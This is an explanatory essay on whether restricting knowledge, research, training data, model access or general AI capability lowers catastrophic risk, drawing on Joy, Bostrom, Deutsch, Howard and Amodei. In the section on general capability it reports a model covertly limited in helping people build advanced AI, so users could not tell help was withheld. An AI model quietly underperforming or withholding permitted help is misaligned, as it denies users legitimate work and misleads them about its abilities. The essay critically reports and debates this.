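# Does restricting knowledge or intelligence reduce catastrophic risk?

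## What is being restricted, and why it is disputed

Governments, scientists and companies sometimes limit what other people can learn or do, in the hope of preventing a catastrophe. For example, on 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable AI model it had yet offered to the general public, but blocked it from answering almost all questions about biology. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests its makers judge dangerous, passed those questions to an older, weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many people with harmless questions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it restricted the model because the same abilities that help a researcher develop a treatment could help someone else develop a biological weapon.

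People disagree about whether holding back knowledge or intelligence in this way makes a catastrophe less likely. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an event that kills or disables hundreds of thousands of people or more. Some argue that knowledge is not dangerous in itself, and that most people who study threats work on defence, so restrictions hinder many more defenders than attackers. Others answer that a few attackers are enough to cause a catastrophe once the skill needed for mass harm becomes easy to acquire. A third group expects the skill to spread whatever anyone does, and wants to use the time before then to build defences.

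The dispute is harder to settle because much harmful knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both good and harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule strict enough to stop all work on how venom harms people would also have stopped the drug. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) argues more generally that measures against the risks of a dual-use technology would probably restrict its benefits too.

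### Where the modern dispute began

The argument took its present shape in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the magazine Wired by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need no large facilities or rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat. Instead he proposed what he called relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, and the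 international convention of 1972 that followed. The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the convention forbids states to develop and stockpile weapons but leaves the underlying biology open to study. Joy conceded that the newer technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses, so checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

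Eleven years later Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, named this worry in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as a blueprint, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, since a skilled developer may only need to learn that something is possible. Drawing attention to public facts can also be hazardous, because an adversary faces a huge number of ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Trying to suppress information can draw attention to it too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response is to do nothing,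 because ignorance carries its own dangers and restrictions on information have often served special interests. People who meet the concept second-hand may miss this and mistake it for an argument for secrecy. The paper closes with two opposed responses and does not choose between them. One is to judge field by field which knowledge to promote and which to impede, and the other is to stay loyal to free inquiry and accept that it sometimes does harm.

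### Five things a restriction can act on

"Restricting knowledge" now covers at least five different acts, and a successful argument against one may not apply to another. Joy wanted to halt research, and Bostrom wrote about information of every kind. Neither was discussing a company that sells access to an AI model able to answer questions about almost anything.

Published facts are the hardest to restrict. Joy observed that nobody has to mine or refine an idea. Anyone can also copy it, so a ban imposed after publication comes too late to stop people who kept a copy.

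If research is stopped before it is done, there are no copies of the results to track down. In the 1970s, after biologists had learned to put DNA from one organism into another, scientists called for a moratorium until they had assessed the risks and agreed on safety guidelines. The halt was temporary, because their meeting at Asilomar in California opened the way to governed research. A current candidate for restraint is mirror life, meaning organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Prominent scientists warned about such research in 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the fear that nothing on earth could break such organisms down. The benefits lost through this kind of restraint are hard to measure because they never come to exist. Mirror-image molecules might, for instance,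 make medicines that last longer in the body.

A third target is an AI model's training data. Developers can leave out material on pathogens so that the model doesn't learn it, though people can still find it in libraries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists this among safeguards for biology, many of which still lack thorough testing.

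Companies can also restrict access to a finished model. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access. At the most restricted level, no outsider can use the model. The middle levels include chat applications and interfaces for programmers, some of which let customers adapt the model. Open-weight models are less restricted, since anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The least restricted releases also include the code and training data, with no limits on use. Companies can also give some people more access than others. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic at first gave it to a small group of computer-security defenders and infrastructure providers, an arrangement known as trusted access.

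The broadest target is general AI capability, meaning how able models become at all tasks, including those unrelated to weapons. Fable 5 is again an example. In the system card, a technical document that accompanies a model, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's usefulness to people building the most advanced AI systems. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the company's reason: recent models can speed up their own development. The limits worked covertly, and a day after the release Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had walked the policy back. A restriction on general capability takes effect before anyone has chosen what to use the model for, so if it works, it slows the search for cures along with everything else.

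### How a served model differs from a published fact

A company that runs a model on its own computers and sends out only the answers has far more control than a publisher, who cannot take back a page that someone has read and rarely learns what the reader did with it. Anthropic stores all traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It can also withdraw the service, as it did after the June release, when it suspended access to both models and then restored it. A company keeps this control only while it alone holds the weights, the parameters that make up the trained model. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.

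The served model is the more worrying of the two in another respect, because it can coach people as they learn a practical skill. People can write down and copy explicit knowledge, such as a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words, such as the feel of dough that has been kneaded enough. A beginner with only a recipe has to acquire that skill by baking a series of bad loaves. An AI model can shorten the series by looking at a photograph of a bad loaf, asking how long the dough stood and suggesting a change.

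Amodei worries that a model could guide a person of average ability through a long, error-prone process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer. This help would go beyond "merely fixed or static knowledge." Bengio and colleagues agree that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and can troubleshoot by video and audio in real time. They also cite experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hinder novices. Researchers need experiments, rather than the analogy with baking, to find out how much laboratory skill a person can learn through a screen.

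### The parts of misuse risk

Knowledge of either kind is only part of what an attack requires. To do mass harm, a person needs the intent to do it and the capability to carry it out, along with materials, an opportunity and a vulnerable target. Because the subject here is misuse, the intent is human. AI systems that pursue their own aims raise a different question, which Bengio and colleagues treat separately from malicious use.

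Official methods divide the matter in much the same way. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* combines the intent of malicious actors, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one percentage for how likely an attack is. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, from the American agency for emergency management, gives a widely used formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

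Because the chances of completing each step are multiplied, the effect of help with one step depends on the others. Suppose a plan has four steps and someone has an even chance of managing each. The chance of managing all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in sixteen. A tool that makes one step certain doubles the overall chance to one in eight. But if the person has no way to obtain the materials, the overall chance is zero with or without the tool.

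In real plans, the factors depend on one another. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* uses sets of three terms: a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Each scenario is a chain of steps that starts when someone forms a harmful intention, and time, cost, knowledge, resources and safeguards all affect the odds at each step. AI increases the risk if it raises the probability or the consequence, unless the other falls by more. For example, an attacker who aims for greater damage may have to choose a harder plan, which is more likely to fail, and a more alarming attack may also provoke a stronger public response. The framework clarifies the question, but nobody has the data to fill in the numbers, so risk managers rely on expert judgement.

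"Capability is the hazard" is a claim about one factor in this product. People who make it assume that enough others already have the intent and can get the materials, or that nobody can do much about either, so lack of skill is what holds attackers back. Joy's "knowledge alone" is the purest form of this claim. Someone who thinks materials are the real obstacle, or that hardly anyone wants mass harm, can agree that AI models make people more capable and still expect the risk to change little.

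The same knowledge can also affect two terms in the formula. A better understanding of a virus may raise an attacker's capability, but it may also lead to a vaccine that lowers everyone else's vulnerability. The overlap is closer in computer security, where an attacker and a defender may be searching for the same flaw, one to exploit it and the other to repair it. The formula does not show which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between the two fields.

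### Measuring what a tool adds

The usual measure of a change in capability is uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with not having the tool. If 40 in 100 people complete a difficult tax form correctly with a search engine, and 60 in 100 do so with an AI model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift depends heavily on the comparison, and would probably be larger here if the model were compared with having no help at all.

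Bengio and colleagues give internet access as a typical baseline for measuring uplift. Testing people on actual weapons work could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it used "uplift" more narrowly, to mean help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources. A tool that only saves time would not count under that definition, although saving six months may well determine whether somebody gives up.

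Marginal risk applies the comparison to society as a whole. It is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A new street map adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary in a town where every household owns one. Judging a technology by its marginal risk avoids blaming developers for dangers that already existed, and Bengio and colleagues describe this as one approach to judging the release of open-weight models. They say its weakness is that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5 per cent over the previous level, the risk ends up 63 per cent higher, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

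## The case that knowledge is not the hazard

Some scientists, philosophers and software developers accept that people can misuse what they learn, but think that restrictions on knowledge act on the wrong part of the risk. Their argument runs in five steps:

1. To do mass harm, a person needs intent, materials and opportunity as well as knowledge.
2. The great majority of people who study threats do so to prevent them.
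3. The knowledge that attackers could use is also the knowledge from which people build defences.
4. Restrictions bind the law-abiding majority more than they bind determined attackers.
5. Restriction therefore tends to leave society less safe.

Steps 1 to 4 could all be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose a rule makes a thousand vaccine researchers each lose a month of work and stops one person from releasing a pandemic virus. Most people would be glad of the rule, even though it hinders far more defenders than attackers. So supporters of the argument also have to show that the lost work would have prevented more harm than the attacker would have done, and much of the dispute is about whether it would have.

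### What an attacker needs besides knowledge

An AI model that describes a weapon does no damage until somebody builds the weapon and uses it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, based a policy on this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps licences to develop them. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with models and leave development alone. Governments could also secure the places where information turns into a physical threat, such as chemical laboratories. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he wrote, hardening every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computing devices.

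Biologists who build AI tools point to the same obstacle. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a June 2026 summary by a community of protein designers, describes turning a digital design into a working protein as the largest barrier. It cites a report in which the US National Academies found that AI does not remove the difficulty of producing and testing pathogens in a laboratory.

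However, knowledge can lower the other barriers. Many companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders, but Rosetta Commons describes studies in which AI tools designed variants of known threats that standard screening software could miss. Materials may also be less of an obstacle than they once were. *Weapons and Hope*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts nuclear weapons, "big bombs possessed by big countries", with newer weapons that can be microscopic and within reach of terrorist groups.

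In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a 2023 podcast, the psychologist Steven Pinker points to a different obstacle, the need for other people. More sophisticated systems take more people to create, and those people work under the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions. He therefore thinks a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments put together. But when he discussed whether someone might use AI to engineer a virus, and whether defenders would outwit that person, he said, "I think we don't know the answer." His doubt is reasonable, because an AI model might do some of the work for which an attacker would once have needed colleagues.

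Intent, materials and opportunity matter, which is a good reason to guard them. But this justifies leaving knowledge unrestricted only while those other requirements remain hard to meet.

### Most people who study threats want to prevent them

Howard wrote that "most people are not Bad Guys," and he expected most people to use powerful models to create and protect. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, guessed in his conversation with Pinker that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

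The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, and two years later published his side in The New York Review of Books, citing the history of biological weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all ran large programmes after the Second World War. But Dyson wrote that the great majority of biologists had nothing to do with weapons, and that the few who did were mostly against them. The strongest American opponent, the biologist Matthew Meselson, was a neighbour of Henry Kissinger. Meselson convinced Kissinger that the American programme endangered the United States more than any enemy, partly because terrorists might get hold of the weapons. Kissinger convinced President Nixon, who ended the programme in 1969.

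But a careful majority gives little protection when one person can do the damage. A town can burn down even if 999 of its 1,000 residents are careful with fire. Deutsch's own guess implies that about eighty people in the world today are seriously dangerous. He told the writer Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016) that in some ways knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity."

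Howard replies that the majority can protect everyone else if it has good tools. He asks what could make people safer than having "the massive diversity and expertise of human society" use AI to look for threats. Having many people search probably helps most when any one of them can solve the problem for everybody, as when a volunteer finds a flaw in widely used software. It helps less when a defence requires a clinical trial, a factory and millions of people willing to have an injection.

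### One body of knowledge with two uses

Defenders also often need the knowledge that a restriction would withhold. Rosetta Commons reports that many scientists expect biological AI to help biodefence more than it helps attackers, because the software that can alter a threat can also help people create antitoxins, diagnostic methods and treatments.

Dyson found the same thought in *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 speech to the English Parliament against the licensing of books. Milton granted that books could do terrible harm and might "chance to spring up armed men," but he objected to censors stopping a book before anyone could read it. He argued that good and evil come from the same material, so "remove that, and ye remove them both alike." He wanted the authorities to watch the effects of books and punish any harm afterwards. Dyson suggested replacing the word "book" with "experiment".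 Dyson did not think Parliament's fears were silly, since people were killing one another over religious doctrine when Milton wrote.

The analogy fails on timing. The threat of punishment can deter a publisher, and readers can argue with a bad book, but neither remedy stops a virus that is already spreading. Dyson's own example of good practice was also a restraint in advance. He credited the ten-month moratorium on gene-splicing in the 1970s, and the later guidelines that forbade the most dangerous experiments, with 25 years free of serious health hazards. He opposed censorship of research by national or international authorities. But he even wrote of biology that "The dangers arise from knowledge", and he argued the extreme libertarian side at Davos because the organisers had asked him to. His essay makes a better case for letting scientists govern themselves than for letting them do whatever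 they like.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, writes that deeper understanding leads to technologies with "ever more power to both improve and damage the world." Anyone who expects the improvement to exceed the damage needs a further reason, because the fact that both come from the same knowledge doesn't show which will be greater.

### Deutsch on the growth of knowledge

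Deutsch makes a very general argument from what he calls a momentous dichotomy: either the laws of physics forbid a change in the physical world, or someone with the right knowledge can bring it about. He thinks there can be no third case, because if people always failed to do something, whatever they knew, that regularity would itself follow from a law of physics. No such law forbids curing a disease, for instance. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch defines optimism as the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge" and that reason and science can supply that knowledge.

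Nobody can tell in advance which knowledge a problem will require. Deutsch told Pinker that nobody in 1900 would have expected the uranium atom to help produce electricity. A machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch was discussing artificial minds, but the point applies to any rule that closes off a subject, because the people who write the rule cannot know which remedies they are giving up. They also cannot know which weapons they are giving up, and the study of uranium led to nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power.

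Dangers are as hard to foresee as remedies. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* summarises his view that people cannot validly assign probabilities to events that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. A society therefore has to meet surprises with the knowledge it already has and its ability to learn more. Deutsch thinks protecting that ability matters more than protecting any particular piece of knowledge. The ability to learn depends on what the philosopher Karl Popper called traditions of criticism, the habits and institutions that let people question authority and correct mistakes.

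Open societies have these traditions, which closed societies suppress. *The beginning of infinity optimism* (2017), a reader's notes on Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes him as calling an optimistic civilisation "open to suggestion, tolerant of dissent". If he is right, an open society can learn faster than its enemies, but it loses some of that advantage each time it forbids a subject.

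Deutsch's argument is an attractive one for protecting free inquiry in general. It is much less useful for judging a particular restriction, which may cover one kind of experiment and leave the rest of science and all of politics open to criticism. Deutsch also rules out probabilities, so he cannot say that the defence will probably come before the attack.

### Defences that come too late

Deutsch distinguishes problems that people can solve from problems that they will solve. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book, he writes that when people try to improve things and fail, it is always "because we did not know enough, in time." Timing matters a great deal in an epidemic. If cases double every week, they grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks and a millionfold in twenty, so scientists who are able to make a vaccine may still finish it too late for most of the people who need it.

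Harris pressed Deutsch on this gap with a story about two surgeons on an island. A friend has appendicitis, and the surgeons know exactly how to operate, but everything on the island is as soft as cheese, so they cannot make a scalpel. Deutsch agreed that there might be no knowledge that could save the friend there. He did not think this damaged his principle, because the laws of physics limit what people can do in a given place and time.

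Deutsch told Harris that he found both success and failure plausible for civilisation, and that fear of failure was "very rational" because it makes people work to prevent it. When Horgan asked what worried him most, he said that people with evil ideologies might have weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan for defending others against them. *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015) records Deutsch's debate with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. Rees's position seriously challenges Deutsch's, because a government can have the knowledge to prevent a disaster and fail to use it.

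In *The Bright Side*, Deutsch tells a story about a condemned prisoner who wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. In that year the king might die, or the prisoner might think of some other way to please him. Deutsch tells the story to show that people should leave room for solutions they cannot yet imagine. But it also shows how useful a year's delay can be, and many supporters of restriction want such a delay.

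Some writers who share Deutsch's attachment to the Enlightenment would rather speed up research. If a weapon would appear in ten years and the remedy in twenty, doubling the speed of all research would bring them in five years and ten, and shorten the dangerous gap between them from ten years to five. But this calculation includes only the time needed for invention. People also have to manufacture the remedy and distribute it almost everywhere, while an attacker may need to use the weapon only once. Faster research does not necessarily speed up manufacturing or distribution.

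Deutsch and Pinker allow for exceptions. When Walker asked whether they would ever halt or slow a technology, Pinker suggested gain-of-function research on virulent viruses, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Deutsch agreed that there might be an argument for a moratorium on such research in some circumstances. He also distinguished halting research from keeping it secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme.

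Pinker thought that societies could sometimes avoid a weapon without a ban, by never funding the enormous effort needed to invent it. Deutsch expected this only to delay the weapon, because the cost keeps falling. He put more faith in deterrence. He said that nuclear weapons in the hands of Enlightenment countries give the world "decades of leeway" in which to suppress hostile states, but that "we're doomed" unless people eventually find a way to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors.

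Deterrence does little to stop a person who expects to die or escape detection. It also depends on unequal access. Deutsch himself said the atomic bomb would not have been an effective weapon if everybody had had it. His overall position therefore leaves more room for keeping dangerous capabilities from some people than his general defence of knowledge suggests.

### Whom a restriction binds

Deutsch's main doubt about moratoria was that bad actors would ignore them whenever doing so could give them a military advantage. The history of the 1972 biological weapons convention supports his doubt. The United States and Britain gave up their programmes, while the Soviet Union signed the convention and went on developing and stockpiling weapons until its collapse in 1991. Yet Dyson, who recounts this history, judged that "we are far better off with it than without it", because otherwise no country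 would have legal grounds to complain about a weapons programme or to act against one. A restriction can be worth having even if the worst offenders break it. The countries that obeyed the convention also lost little by doing so, which would not have been true of a ban on the underlying biology.

Howard expected attackers to evade restrictions on AI models easily. They could get a model through bribery, blackmail or theft, or train their own for about $100 million, his rough estimate of what OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost. Honest users would get only a limited service. Rosetta Commons reports that some biologists similarly fear badly designed safeguards would hold back poorly funded researchers who rely on open-source software to study and counter disease.

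"Determined attackers" covers very different people, though. An intelligence service may well be able to steal a model or train one. A lone person with a grievance probably can't, and may be the one who would gain most from its help. A restriction that stops only people like this can still reduce the risk. But as Howard pointed out, someone who steals a model can pass copies to friends for nothing, so restricting a model achieves little unless the company also guards the weights well.

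### Who keeps access

Howard worried most about the people whom a restriction would exempt. He argued that no one can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than an engineer can build a computer that nobody could use to send a blackmail threat. If regulators insist on a guarantee, the public can have only a narrow service, while people inside the company keep the full model. They can use it to build better models faster than anyone outside, so their lead grows. Anyone who craves power then has good reason to seek a job at the company, or a seat on the board that issues the licences. Howard thought imbalances of this size had historically ended in violence and the subjection of whole societies. About six weeks earlier, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which he wrote with a philosopher and a computer scientist,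 had similarly argued that history gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself.

Three years later, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, raises the same concern more moderately in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, and that centralising access can therefore seem reasonable. But he objects that "a handful of private companies" are coming to decide who can work with the most advanced systems. He does not want openness at all costs, and proposes a research commons with enough shared resources to compete with those companies. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post from the same month, mentions other proposed controllers of AI, each of which would also concentrate power: the government, a "safety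 conscious" laboratory, or an AI system that reliably shares human aims.

Enforcement could concentrate power further. Howard noted that people train AI models on the same kind of processor that they use for computer games, and that gamers could pool their machines over the internet. To stop them, a government would have to monitor personal computers. Other defenders of liberal government have raised a similar objection to Bostrom's later suggestion that some inventions might make worldwide surveillance necessary. They argue that a state with that much power would itself be a catastrophic risk, because governments have committed mass killings before and nobody could ensure that this one used its power to prevent disasters rather than to crush its opponents. This is a strong reason to oppose worldwide surveillance, but a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that companies must check orders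 for DNA.

Howard's predictions are also hard to combine. If anyone can copy a model, a few companies cannot keep it to themselves for long, and if they succeed, attackers won't have it either. Both predictions can hold together only while governments and criminals have copies and honest people do not. Howard described such a world but gave little reason to think it would last. Publishing the weights would not fully correct the imbalance either, because making full use of a large model takes a great deal of computing power. Howard himself feared a feudal society in which a small elite owned that power, and Konwinski's commons would do more to address this than publishing the weights.

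Howard also believed that regulators could wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. AI has since advanced so fast that the forecast is hard to rely on. But his argument about power doesn't depend on it, because he was asking what would happen if AI became the most powerful technology in history. The argument applies most directly when a company writes and enforces a restriction that could benefit it. Anthropic's short-lived, covert limits on Fable 5's help with building advanced AI are an example, because they restricted potential competitors.

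## The case that a few enabled people are enough

A well-meaning majority keeps people safe only while the few who mean harm can't do much damage on their own. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argues that AI could end that protection. He took the section's heading, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's essay.

### How ability could reach people who have only the motive

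Amodei starts from a premise that opponents of restriction share, that mass harm takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. As long as only a small number of highly trained people could release one, the risk from lone individuals stays fairly low.

He adds that people with the ability may be less likely than average to have the motive. Somebody able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality. Scientific training takes years of patience and gives people reasons to value their future, so it may screen out would-be murderers even though nobody designed it to.

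A hypothetical example shows how much protection there could be if few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out a mass attack. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 have the skill and 1,000 have the wish. If the two were unrelated, one in 10,000 malicious people would be skilled, so the expected number with both would be 0.1. A negative correlation would make it even lower. If a tool then gave everyone the skill, the number would rise to 1,000 without anyone becoming more malicious.

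Ability and the motive to attack rarely go together, but there have been exceptions. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. He thinks such people became famous because they are so unusual. Evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated seems to count against this. Amodei answers that if an attack requires great ability, the people who succeed at it will be able, even if few able people want to attack. He predicts that less able people would begin to carry out such attacks if they required less ability, as they already do with school shootings. His answer works less well for educated terrorists whose attacks took little skill, because uneducated people could have carried out those attacks too.

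AI matters to the argument because a model that coached a loner through a long process could give them a virologist's ability without requiring a virologist's training, career or temperament. Amodei also worries that AI could help people who already have the expertise do more damage. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he fears that a small chance, added up over millions of people and a few years, becomes a serious one.

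The arithmetic behind this fear is simple. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding in any year, the chance of at least one success in *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

Deutsch's guess implies about eighty seriously dangerous people. If each has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success is about 8 per cent in the first year and 55 per cent over ten years. If each has one chance in a million, the ten-year figure is below 0.1 per cent. Whether a few people are enough therefore depends on their chance of success as much as on their number. AI models might change that chance a great deal without changing the number of people.

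### The objections Amodei answers

In 2023 sceptics told Amodei that anyone could find the necessary information on Google. He replies that this was never true because, although genomes are freely available, certain key steps and much practical know-how are not. He writes that by the end of that year models were clearly providing information on some steps that Google could not.

Sceptics then objected that models could supply theory but could not help someone from start to finish. He cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. By January 2026 he believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree but no biology training through the whole process. These are a company's judgements of its own products,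 and trials are a better test. A doubling also means little without knowing the starting chance, which could still be very small when doubled.

Others would rather stop attackers when they try to order custom DNA. Amodei supports legally requiring the companies that make it to screen orders, but US federal law did not require this when he wrote. He regards screening as an addition to safeguards on models, not a replacement for them.

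He thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that even if models could help, the people who would gain most from the help may not use it. Many violent loners are unstable and impatient, and a plan that takes months demands persistence. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that attract many violent people.

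Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, often put great time and effort into an attack. He adds that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". The point about ideology is good because the hijackers were real people with the patience that loners lack. The last point is weaker because an attack requires more than motive.

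He also writes in a footnote that murderers copy one another, so that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common afterwards, without any change in technology to explain it. If he is right, would-be killers may ignore biological weapons for years simply because they are not in fashion. A single well-publicised attack could change that, so a long period without attacks would be weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

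### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Amodei is writing about one technology. Seven years earlier, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked more generally whether some discovery could make destruction so easy that a society like today's would not survive it.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck because humanity has not been especially careful.

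To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the imagined world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but could have persuaded them only by telling them the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Nobody could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

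Nature does not work like that, but nobody knew this in 1933. Physicists would have made the discovery in their ordinary work, whatever the answer turned out to be.

Bostrom defines his hypothesis carefully. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. An attack that killed a million would be a catastrophe on almost anyone's definition and still fall far short of his. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the way the world is now, and it has three features:

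- **Limited policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
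- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom describes several ways a world could be vulnerable, including weapons that reward whichever state strikes first. Vulnerability to individuals depends on both how easy an attack is and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. A technology can therefore be a black ball even if most people can't use it.

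By his rough estimate, halving the number of people who want destruction, the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how powerful a future weapon would be, or therefore whether devastating civilisation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number required lies between the old total and half of it. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If the number required is equally likely to fall within any of three powers of ten, there is a 10 per cent chance that halving makes the difference. With six powers of ten, the chance is 5 per cent.

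This pessimism doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes. If any one attacker could kill a million people, and successful attackers were rare, halving their number would nearly halve the risk. Efforts to dissuade people from mass violence may therefore do much more to prevent the attacks Amodei fears than to prevent the end of civilisation.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not.

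### The friendly world

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis, that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He intends it as a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, not its strict negation, with a range of positions in between. As worded, both hypotheses could be true, because technology might make it very likely that somebody kills a fifth of humanity without enabling anyone to kill the rest.

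Nielsen thinks whether the world is friendly or vulnerable is a "fundamental crux" in disputes about catastrophic risk, because it determines what people think science policy is for. In a friendly world, it makes sense to pursue basic research as fast as possible and ban only products that turn out badly, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. Nielsen believed this for most of his life. In a vulnerable world, the same policy will eventually produce a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple, cheap and immensely destructive technology that is almost impossible to govern, and a ban would then come too late. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about today's AI models and still disagree about restricting them, because only one of them expects such recipes to exist.

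He expected people to divide into those two camps, but found a third group who would rather not discuss the question. They act as if the world were friendly, without having to defend that assumption. He also thinks people's answers depend heavily on their training. Physicists, chemists and biologists have seen simple rules produce shocking results, and economists mostly haven't. Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives".

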